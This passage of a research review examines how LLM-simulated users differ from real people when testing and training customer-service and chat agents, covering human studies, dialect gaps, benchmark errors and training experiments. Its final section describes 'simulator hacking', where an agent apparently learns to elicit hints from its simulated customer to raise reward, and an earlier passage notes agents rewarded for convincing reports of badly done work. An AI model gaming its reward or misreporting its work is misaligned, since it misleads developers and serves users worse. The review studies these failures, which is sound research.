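The database check matched people's judgments no better. Participants judged 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations successful. They judged 33% of the full-reward conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful, so at most 67% seemed successful to them. Conversations that passed the check were therefore no more likely to seem successful to the person in them. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same in both groups.

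Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Participants could answer that company policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, and 81% of the conversations with that answer earned full reward. The agent had done its job, but the customer did not get what they wanted. A binary score cannot distinguish that outcome from a completed task.

The participants' answers can also be wrong about what happened. If an agent exchanged the wrong lamp and reported that all was well, the database check would give it zero, but the participant, who had no lamp to receive, might well tick "task completed". The 70.6% therefore includes both good service that the check scored as failure and mistakes that the participant didn't notice. An agent trained on the database check alone would be penalised for some acceptable solutions, while one trained on the questionnaire alone would be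 rewarded for some convincing reports of work it had done badly.

### Asking the simulator to behave more like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulator's faults with a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks.

| Share of turns | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
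|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Politeness moved towards the human rate, but uncertainty overshot it. A simulator instructed to show frustration became less emotional. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The Dice formula exaggerates some of these changes. A fall in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% is only six turns in a thousand, but it lowers that Dice score from 100 to 70. However, the calibration error, which does not depend on the formula, also grew from 0.18 to 0.29, so the new prompt made the simulator a worse guide to the agent's success with people.

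Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, had more success by searching for a prompt automatically. They started with a program that wrote ten personas for a task, such as a distracted commuter or a sceptic who guards their privacy. Each persona then talked to an agent. A classifier estimated how human the conversations looked, and a second measure showed how well the ten personas together covered the range of human behaviour in the Carnegie Mellon data. A language model edited the program using these results, for up to 70 rounds.

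On airline and retail tasks, the evolved customers averaged 74.5 across the four behaviour scores, compared with 57.1 for the default simulator and 93.4 for real people. Personas that a model wrote in one go averaged only 48.9, which is consistent with the prompt's failure. In a blind test on retail conversations, 16 people judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

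The search optimised much the same features that the behaviour scores measure, so part of the rise from 57.1 to 74.5 was to be expected. The blind test is stronger evidence, and an agent that learned from conversations with these customers also did somewhat better with 36 live participants. But *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), which develops a rival method, found that convincing simulated customers can be poor predictors of how an agent will do with people. It compared simulators with 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations. When GPT-5.4 mini played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by 9 percentage points. With the evolved personas the gap was 22 points, although the customers looked much more human. Two other models showed the same pattern. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make the writing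 more natural but also change how cooperative the customer is, and so how difficult the task is.

### Harder for some speakers than for others

Simulated users are too easy on average, but they can also be too hard. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran a second human study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found errors in both directions.

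The first experiment varied the simulator on all 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That 8.9-point change is enough to hide a real difference between two agents or create a false one.

To choose tasks for the human study, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is 50% by design. Each participant attempted four of them.

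With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than five points below its rate with the simulator. That gap was small because larger differences at separate difficulty levels partly cancelled out, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

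Chance explains some of the unexpected results on the hardest tasks. An agent that normally succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), so a few such tasks probably ended up in the lowest group. The agent would then have scored above zero on a second try even with the same simulator. Chance explains the result at the 60% level less well. The agent averaged 67.8% over all retail tasks with this simulator, so a repeat should have scored slightly above 60% rather than falling to 39%. However, each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change its score considerably.

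The differences between groups of speakers are based on more data. The study recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect or country. The table covers people aged 18 to 34, the only age group the study included in all four countries.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
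| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulator's errors were largest for Indian participants and speakers of African American English. Part of every error in the table is noise, because random variation always adds to an absolute difference and 40 people with four tasks each provide only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. The noise is similar for all five groups, so it does not explain why their errors differ, but a gap of two or three points means little. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

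The contrast was clearer within the United States, where the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55 it was 19 points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American English. The agent chose the right action but entered the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. All the speakers of Standard American English in the comparison were White and all the speakers of African American English were Black, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from dialect.

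These figures change the meaning of the 14-point advantage in the Carnegie Mellon study. On Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, the simulated customer was no easier on average than a speaker of Standard American English (50% against 50.6%), but more than ten points easier than a speaker of African American English. A company that tunes an agent on such a simulator could see a good score and miss that the agent serves one group of customers much worse.

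Changing the simulator's prompt reduced these errors for some groups and increased them for others. Telling the simulator to use fewer polite words reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The same instruction also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai improved the fit to Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi worsened the fit to Kenyan participants by 8.6.

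### Simulators that leak or invent information

Some simulator errors show up without a human study because the simulator breaks its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked seven simulators for such errors on 375 retail, airline, telecom and banking tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's instructions into about six pass-or-fail criteria, such as not giving an account number before the agent asks for it, and graded the conversations against them. A conversation counted as faithful only if the simulated customer met every criterion.

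The share of faithful conversations ranged from 60% to 86%, depending on the simulator. The same agent's average reward varied by 15.2 points across simulators, from 64.4% to 79.6%. The customer committed a breach in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

Most breaches were leaks, such as when a telecom customer opened by giving a name and phone number that the agent had not yet requested. In others, the simulated customer made things up. One said it was switching off airplane mode but never operated the mock phone, which stayed in airplane mode. The agent still got full reward for that task.

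The agent's success rate was on average only 4 percentage points lower when the customer leaked information too early, and in about half of the comparisons it was higher. This weakens one of Zhou and colleagues' explanations for the "easy mode", at least with an agent as strong as GPT-5.5, which can get a missing phone number by asking. Success fell by about 51 points when the customer abandoned the goal or stopped too soon, but this happened less than a third as often as leaks.

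Even a harmless leak is a problem for training. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions when the customer leaked information, but it received the same reward. GRPO would therefore reinforce these conversations as strongly as those in which the agent had to find things out, and an agent trained on a leaky simulator would get less practice at asking questions. Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent to test whether it loses the habit of asking.

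Their measure misses some skipped steps. A program that recorded the mock phone's operations showed that the customer had skipped a required step in 54 telecom conversations, and in 23 of these Claude Opus 4.8 had marked every criterion as passed. The measure also tests obedience rather than realism, so a real caller who begins, quite normally, with "It's John Smith, my number is..." would fail.

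Smaller models go wrong more often. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 50 conversations by two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and sorted the failures. In a third of them the simulator confused parts of its goal, for example by returning an item it should have exchanged. In 23% it contradicted its instructions. One simulated customer, who wasn't supposed to have a credit card at hand, made up a card number to complete a booking. Others ended the chat early or ran out of turns.

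However, *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use apps on a person's behalf, reports that only 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong, and that the agent's score barely changed when a different model played the user. The researchers judged for themselves whether a person would have answered similarly, without comparing the replies with real people's replies. Even so, the result suggests that a simulator is more dependable when it mainly answers an agent's questions than when it has to pursue a complicated request through a long conversation.

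### Faulty tasks and people playing a part

Both human studies inherit τ-bench's mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. The agent should refuse many of the airline requests, and doing nothing leaves the database in the same state as refusing. The company rules are also ambiguous in places. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a later release of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks and now requires opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the same clause.

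The check on the agent's messages can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer in τ²-bench who cancels two bookings and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The agent fails because the benchmark requires the text "1628".

Developers who reuse τ-bench's code can introduce a scoring error. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that the benchmark's reward function fills the database with the correct solution to compare it with the agent's work, then leaves it there. The benchmark's own program reads the result early enough to be unaffected, but Chen's program scored the conversations afterwards, so it graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting the error reduced the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of four agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and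 the one that had ranked first dropped to third.

Faulty tasks distort the comparison between people and simulators less than they distort the scores, because both groups of customers faced the same faults. They matter more for the disagreement between participants and the database check. Some of the conversations that people judged successful despite a reward of zero may be cases like the $708 answer, where the participant was right. Repairing the tasks would probably reduce the 70.6%, but the check would still not measure tedium, rudeness or a disappointing refusal.

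The range of people was narrow too. All of Zhou and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, 89% had English as their main language and 66% were White. Seshadri and colleagues covered a wider range of people, but only for retail tasks in English and with an older agent. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, five simulators kept roughly the same order on the index. But they had no human conversations with Gemini, so they compared simulated customers talking to Gemini with people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

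More important, every participant was playing an assigned role. A crowd worker told to ask for a larger water bottle has to learn the request from a paragraph of instructions and can misread it, unlike a customer who actually wants one. This may inflate the number of mistakes that researchers attribute to people. In 45 failed conversations with human customers, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures, compared with 40.0% in a matched set with simulated customers. They attribute the difference to people's ambiguity and partial compliance, but some of it could equally come from the difficulty of acting out another person's errand. In that case, real customers would be easier to serve than these participants.

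Role-playing can also hide difficulties, because a participant loses nothing if the refund never comes and so has less reason to get angry than a customer whose money is at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) raises this objection to studies that measure simulators against role-players, and uses real purchase outcomes instead. The standard τ-bench simulator is instructed to end the chat only when it has achieved its goal, and a paid participant has a reason to finish the task, but a real customer who is tired of the agent can leave and buy from someone else.

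## One assistant trained against four simulated users, then tested on people

A simulated user can differ a good deal from real people and still be useful for training an assistant, as long as the trained assistant works well with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. Then 283 people compared two of the trained assistants with each other and with the original.

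The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. It was trained on open-ended requests like those people bring to ChatGPT, such as drafting a story or fixing code. There was no company database to check against, so the whole reward came from LLM judges.

### The four simulated users

All four simulators used the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the same sampling temperature (a setting for how random the wording is). They differed in how much of their behaviour came from real people:

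- The basic role-player had instructions to act as a human, begin with vague requests, make little effort and occasionally make mistakes. It wrote every user message, including the first.
- The real-opening role-player began with a message that a real person had written and made up the rest.
- The persona role-player also began with a real message, and drew a character at random for each conversation, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
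- The fine-tuned simulator began with a real message too, but it had learned to write the later ones from real users' messages.

GRPO scores rollouts against each other, so differences between personas could have skewed the comparison. If four rollouts meet a patient user and score 8, while a fifth gives equally good replies to an impatient user and scores 6, the mean is 7.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The fifth rollout then gets an advantage of −2, and training discourages its replies only because the user was harder to please. Suh and colleagues avoided this by using the same persona for every rollout in a group.

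The fine-tuned simulator learned from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers removed duplicates, non-English conversations and prompts that many people had pasted in, which left 268,636 conversations for training. They used the method from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), in which the model reads the assistant's replies and learns to predict what the person wrote next. It also learns to output a marker where the person stopped writing.

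### A hidden goal and two sets of judges

Each practice conversation started from a real one. A language model summarised in one sentence what the person in the real conversation wanted, for example to convert a website into a PDF. This summary, the hidden intent, takes the place of Ψ, the simulator's information about the user, in the earlier notation. The simulator receives it but the assistant doesn't, so the assistant has to work out the goal from messages like "Can you do that for me?"

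The conversation ended when the simulator output its end marker, or after five exchanges. Two LLM judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.1, then read the conversation together with the hidden intent. Each gave a whole-number score from 0 to 10 based on how well the assistant had met the user's goal and how useful and clear its replies were. The reward was the average of the two scores. GRPO compared five rollouts at a time, and one training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

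An assistant trained this way can learn to produce what its particular judges score highly, such as long answers, without becoming more helpful. Suh and colleagues therefore used three other judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for one of their tests, WildBench. It consists of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat that the researchers had kept out of training. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation, and the judges assess that reply on a checklist of about 11 questions, deciding each by majority vote.

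### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test, in which every assistant talked to every simulator. The table gives the average score from the two training judges, rescaled to 0–100. Each column is an assistant and each row is the simulator it talked to. The last row is a second fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with. It was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT.

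| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Basic | Real-opening | Persona | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real-opening role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

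Training against the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, from 68.5 to 88.5. A developer who tested only with that simulator would conclude that the training had worked very well. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored 72.9, 12 points above the untrained assistant but almost 10 below the one trained with that simulator.

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 when tested with the basic role-player, about the same as the assistant trained with that role-player. So training with the basic role-player gave no advantage, even when the same role-player was used for testing.

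The role-play-trained assistant kept 12 of its 20 points with an unfamiliar partner, so Suh and colleagues' description of such assistants as failing to generalise is a little strong. Most of what it learned was useful elsewhere, but some of it worked only with users who write clear and cooperative follow-ups. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell in later turns for both the assistant trained with it and the one trained with the real-opening role-player, but they fell faster for the latter, so the difference between the two grew. When the real-opening role-player played the user, the difference stayed about the same.

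The same two judges gave every score in the table, so the scores can't show whether the judges overrate something that people don't value. The two fine-tuned simulators were also trained the same way and may share faults, as the Cambridge flight-booking simulators did.

### What people preferred

The study randomly assigned each participant to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list and made notes on what they wanted to say. They then wrote to two anonymous assistants at once, for at least five turns. After each turn they picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

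At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices in total. The table shows the results beside those from WildBench. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means no preference.

| Training partner | WildBench checklist items met | Wins over untrained, WildBench | Wins over untrained, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
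| Real-opening role-player | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Persona role-player | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People liked the assistant trained with the basic role-player no better than the untrained one. The 95% confidence interval for its share of choices runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small improvement is possible, but one far below the 20 points seen in simulation. People moderately preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, choosing it 58.1% of the time over the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the basic role-player.

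It is harder to explain why the 12-point difference with the fine-tuned simulator disappeared with people. The participants' comments suggest that the judges' scoring was part of the reason. People credited the assistant trained against the basic role-player with complete drafts and a clean structure, but often found it stiff and too reliant on bullet points. A judge that scores usefulness and clarity may well reward this polish when a person writing a personal statement does not. If so, part of the loss comes from how the judges score, and a better simulator would not remove it.

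The human study doesn't show how much of the fine-tuned simulator's success came from fine-tuning, because that simulator also starts with a real opening message, while the basic role-player invents its own. The WildBench evaluation includes a role-player with real openings. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator beat that role-player's assistant in 60.0% of comparisons, so learning the later messages from people mattered too. Personas added little, as the persona role-player's assistant won only 51.0% of comparisons against the real-opening role-player's assistant, which is within the margin of error.

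On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantage over the one trained with the basic role-player in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on problems with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve them. The human study used only writing tasks, where a better simulator helps most, so its 58.1% result probably overstates the benefit for ordinary use.

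The assistants were also very small by current standards. A version with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same ranking on WildBench, but people tested only the 3-billion-parameter version. A much stronger assistant might already cope with vague or irritable users and gain less from practising on them. Each configuration was trained only once, so the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs.

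### Larger simulators, and no simulator at all

Suh and colleagues found that using a better language model for the persona role-player did not significantly change the performance of the assistant trained against it. That assistant won 61.3% of WildBench comparisons against the untrained one when the role-player used the original Qwen2.5-14B, 60.0% with the newer Qwen3-14B, and 63.3% with Qwen3-32B.

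Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did help. Assistants trained against versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% against the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues think that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns real users' habits more accurately. They point to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real messages, which fell from 4.85 to 4.22 to 4.01 as the simulator grew. But perplexity tracked the win rates only loosely, since its larger fall came between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the win rates barely differed.

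Naous and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they measured the simulators themselves. Their fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did better than the one with 1 billion on all six measures. When Llama chat models role-played the user, the larger model did better on only one of the six.

The strongest reason to doubt simulators is an experiment in which Suh and colleagues trained an assistant without one. They cut off real WildChat conversations after a user's message, had the assistant write the next reply, and rewarded that reply with the same judges. This assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench checklist items, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator, and won 49.3% of their direct comparisons. It also beat all the assistants trained against role-players.

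WildBench favours this kind of training because its test has exactly the same form as the training. In the cross-simulator test, which uses whole conversations, the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator led by 0.9 to 2.2 points. That is a small gain for running a second language model through 100,000 conversations, and people never compared the two assistants. Much of the fine-tuned simulator's benefit may therefore come from real users' messages, which a company with chat logs can also use without simulating anyone.

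### CollabLLM and replies that pay off later

Rewarding an assistant for single replies gives it little reason to ask a question, because the benefit comes only after the user has answered. Simulation can address this weakness. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University, Microsoft and Georgia Tech built a training system for this purpose with a role-playing simulator, and they reported clear gains with people.

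CollabLLM scores a reply by the conversations that could follow it. For each candidate reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue for up to two more turns, and the program repeats this three times. The reward is the average over the three continuations of

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the result with a known target, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem or an existing article. The middle term penalises long conversations. For documents λ is 0.0001, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.2. For code and mathematics λ is five times as large, and the same conversation receives the maximum penalty of 1. The judge's score, from 0 to 1, rewards qualities such as engagement.

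In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also deletes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. Another first asks which options the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. On task score alone, both replies get zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores higher when the scoring looks two turns ahead, because the simulated user answers it and the assistant then writes the correct function.

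Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. Then 201 crowd workers each wrote a document with either the trained model, the original, or the original instructed to ask questions. The paper reports that the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Instructions alone did not achieve this. People using the instructed model took longer than those using the trained one, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over."

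The size of the satisfaction gain is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Among users of the trained model, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% for the original. This difference of 17.6 percentage points matches the published figure, which may therefore describe it rather than a rise in the average rating. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give the difference a margin of error of about 18 points. The trained model also did better on other measures. For example, 63.8% of its users found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original.

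### Why CollabLLM's role-player may have worked

Suh and colleagues copied the prompt for their basic role-player from CollabLLM and gave people the same three kinds of writing task that CollabLLM used. So the prompt and the type of task cannot explain why people liked one assistant but not the other.

In CollabLLM's document tasks, the simulated user could read the complete target article, so it had real details to give when the assistant asked a question. The Berkeley role-player had only a one-sentence summary and had to make up the rest. The rewards also differed, since CollabLLM directly rewarded engagement and penalized length, both of which people notice.

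CollabLLM's assistant also learned from a much stronger model. Wu and colleagues first trained it on conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant, with replies selected by how well simulated continuations of the conversation went. The Berkeley assistant learned only from its own attempts. Some of CollabLLM's success with people may therefore come from imitating GPT-4o, and the study did not include an assistant trained on GPT-4o's conversations without the forward-looking reward.

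The instructions to participants may also have helped. Wu and colleagues told them to share their notes gradually and answer the assistant's questions. The simulated user was similarly told to start with incomplete requests and supply details when asked. This made the participants more like the simulator, so the behaviour gap was probably smaller than it would be with people who paste in all their notes or ignore questions.

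The comparison method could matter too. A CollabLLM participant stayed with one assistant for at least eight turns, long enough to benefit from a good question. In the Berkeley study, both assistants saw the whole shared conversation, so if one asked a useful question, the other could use the answer on the next turn. That design works well for comparing single replies but understates the benefit of planning ahead.

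Wu and colleagues' study does not contradict the finding that a fine-tuned simulator is better, because they did not train an assistant with one. Their study does show that a role-player can be part of a training system that people like. I would put most weight on the target article and the GPT-4o conversations, because both gave the assistant information that the Berkeley role-player could not provide.

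### UserRL and helpful opponents in guessing games

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, also trained assistants against a role-playing simulator and found that the assistants did better with people than with the simulator. The researchers, at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, built eight practice environments, including travel booking, persuasion and guessing games. In most of them, the reward depends on a fixed check, such as whether the agent picked the right flight or guessed the right object. They trained on five environments and kept three for testing.

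Qwen3-32B simulated the user in training because a run needs up to 4 million simulator replies, which would have cost too much with GPT-4o. GPT-4o simulated the user in testing, so the main results show how agents perform with a different simulator from the one they trained with. Averaged over all eight environments, the best agent with 4 billion parameters scored 0.53, compared with 0.29 before training. Scores were generally higher when the researchers also used GPT-4o in training. They think this is partly because the agent was then trained and tested with the same simulator.

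In the human test, people replaced GPT-4o as the user in two guessing games. In one, the agent asks questions to find out what the user is thinking of. The 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 25 of 41 games with GPT-4o (61%) and 32 of 41 with people (78%). GPT-4o answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people gave hints, such as saying that an event was in the past "but not that far".

This is good evidence that the agents could use help from people, but it does not measure a gain from training, because no untrained agent played with people. The hints would probably have helped an untrained agent too. The players were five doctoral students in computer science, and Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary. The students also replaced GPT-4o as judges of the agent's answers, so if they were more generous, some of the improvement came from that.

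UserRL suggests that a role-player can be good enough when the task has a fixed answer. In a guessing game, the user mostly just has to answer truthfully, and the agent is rewarded for finding that answer. An unrealistic user does less damage there than in the Berkeley conversations, where judges scored how well the assistant had served someone whose later wishes the simulator made up. People were also more helpful to the UserRL agent than the simulator was, but a customer waiting for a refund may be less willing to give hints.

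### Why a useful training partner can be a poor airline customer

The Berkeley evidence favours fine-tuned simulators, but UserLM-8B, the fine-tuned model from *Flipping the Dialogue*, did badly in the comparison with airline and retail customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* gives it 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, against 76.0 for the best role-player. It fell short most in how much information it gave and when.

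In open conversation, UserLM-8B behaves much more like a person than GPT-4o does. Naous and colleagues had an assistant say it didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and ask the simulated user for it. UserLM-8B stayed in its role as the one who needed help 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, which otherwise tended to answer the question itself. UserLM-8B was also far better at stopping where the real user had stopped, which GPT-4o almost never did.

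The two tests require different skills. UserLM-8B learned from one-sentence goals that leave out the details, so it had to improvise them. That habit is harmful in τ-bench, where the customer has a paragraph of names, items and conditions and must reproduce them accurately. People also write differently to ChatGPT than to a shop's service agent, who asks for a postcode or an order number. Suh and colleagues give similar reasons for not expecting their own simulator to work in τ-bench.

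UserLM-8B improvised in another experiment by Naous and colleagues, in which GPT-4o helped simulated users with short programming and mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers regard the lower figure as more realistic, but they had no human users on these tasks to confirm it. UserLM-8B mentioned only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and added its own demands in 44% of conversations, compared with 1%. One demand was that a function be called "rabbit", which could make correct code fail an automatic test that expects another name. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore come from the simulator's mistakes rather than natural human vagueness.

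Variety in a simulated user's behaviour can be an advantage for training. UserLM-8B's conversations averaged about 2 to 7 turns, depending on the task, and its wording varied more between attempts than GPT-4o's. An assistant trained with it therefore encounters more kinds of user. The User-Sim Index compares averages, so variety adds little to a simulator's score.

Suh and colleagues found that assistants tended to be better when trained against simulators that matched people in the meaning and length of their messages and in when they ended the conversation. Matching people's use of capital letters or average word length made no visible difference. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that role-players with detailed user profiles can be a cheap substitute for people in testing. However, a simulator that ranks assistants correctly is not necessarily a good one to train against.

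These results don't show that UserLM-8B would be a good simulated user for training a refund agent. The better assistants were trained against the Berkeley simulator, which follows the same recipe but starts from a different model, and they were tested on the same kind of conversation that the simulator had learned from. A service company would have to fine-tune a simulator on its own customers' messages. Suh and colleagues point to the Carnegie Mellon conversations as a first step, but there are only 495 of them, compared with the 268,636 their own simulator learned from.

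## A service agent that learned the habits of its simulated customer

Even a simulator trained on a company's own customers has habits that real people lack, and an agent can earn reward by adapting to those habits without serving anyone better. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this kind of simulator hacking.

LOGIGEN, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Baidu, generates practice tasks for service agents and has produced 20,000 across eight fields. Each comes with a database that enforces the rules of the company in the task. In a generated business travel system, for example, a flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval before the agent can issue the ticket.

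The reward comes from a database check. In their main training runs the researchers also penalised individual turns. They measured how far each turn moved the records towards the correct final state, and used this progress r to adjust the credit:

advantage of the turn = GRPO advantage of the rollout + min(r, 0)

A turn that deletes the wrong booking therefore loses credit even if the agent repairs the damage later, and the agent gets no bonus for turns that make progress.

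### One customer at two temperatures

Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen-32B, a general chat model, on some of these tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer for both, at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other.

Temperature (T) sets how random a model's wording is by changing how the model's scores z for the possible next tokens become probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

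Suppose the agent asks which order the customer means, and the simulator can begin its answer in three ways. At a temperature of 1.0, their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results, which gives 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. The simulated customer then answers the question in nearly the same way every time.

A low sampling temperature makes a simulated customer's habits easier to learn. If one way of asking leads the customer to list every detail of the request, it will work in almost every rollout at a temperature of 0.1, and GRPO will reinforce it. At 1.0, the same question will often get a different answer, so the agent also has to learn what to do when the customer says less.

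The agent with the low-temperature customer earned more reward in training, and sooner. The researchers tested both agents on τ²-bench at intervals during training, with two simulated customers. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the low-temperature agent kept its high score to the end. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model which it had not encountered in training, its retail score peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The other agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

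### What the curves show and what they leave open

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to phrase its messages so that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave extra hints or favourable answers. Unlike the training rewards and the τ²-bench scores, which were measured, this explanation is an inference. The results they present for this experiment are curves, with no conversations that show the agent doing this.

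The customer's turns must have played a part, because changing the customer alone exposed the decline. A customer who reveals a condition or a second choice early, or corrects a wrong guess, can raise even a database score, because the agent no longer has to find out that information itself. The check can't detect these hints because the final records are correct. Replacing a satisfaction score with a database check therefore removes the reward for flattery, but the agent can still be rewarded for relying on hints.

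The higher training reward alone is weak evidence of an exploit, because a customer simulated at low temperature may follow its instructions more consistently and so be easier to serve. The falling score with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, but an agent trained on the same few phrasings for hundreds of steps could also get worse at understanding others without ever drawing out a hint. Comparing how much the customer volunteers per question early and late in training would help distinguish this from an exploit.

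The experiment also covers only one agent model and one pair of customers, and an agent's advantage with the customer it trained with does not always last. In exploratory runs, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Not Every User Says It All*, 2026) trained agents with either a smaller or a larger OpenAI model as the simulated customer. After four passes through the tasks, the agents did better with their own simulator by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this advantage had reversed.

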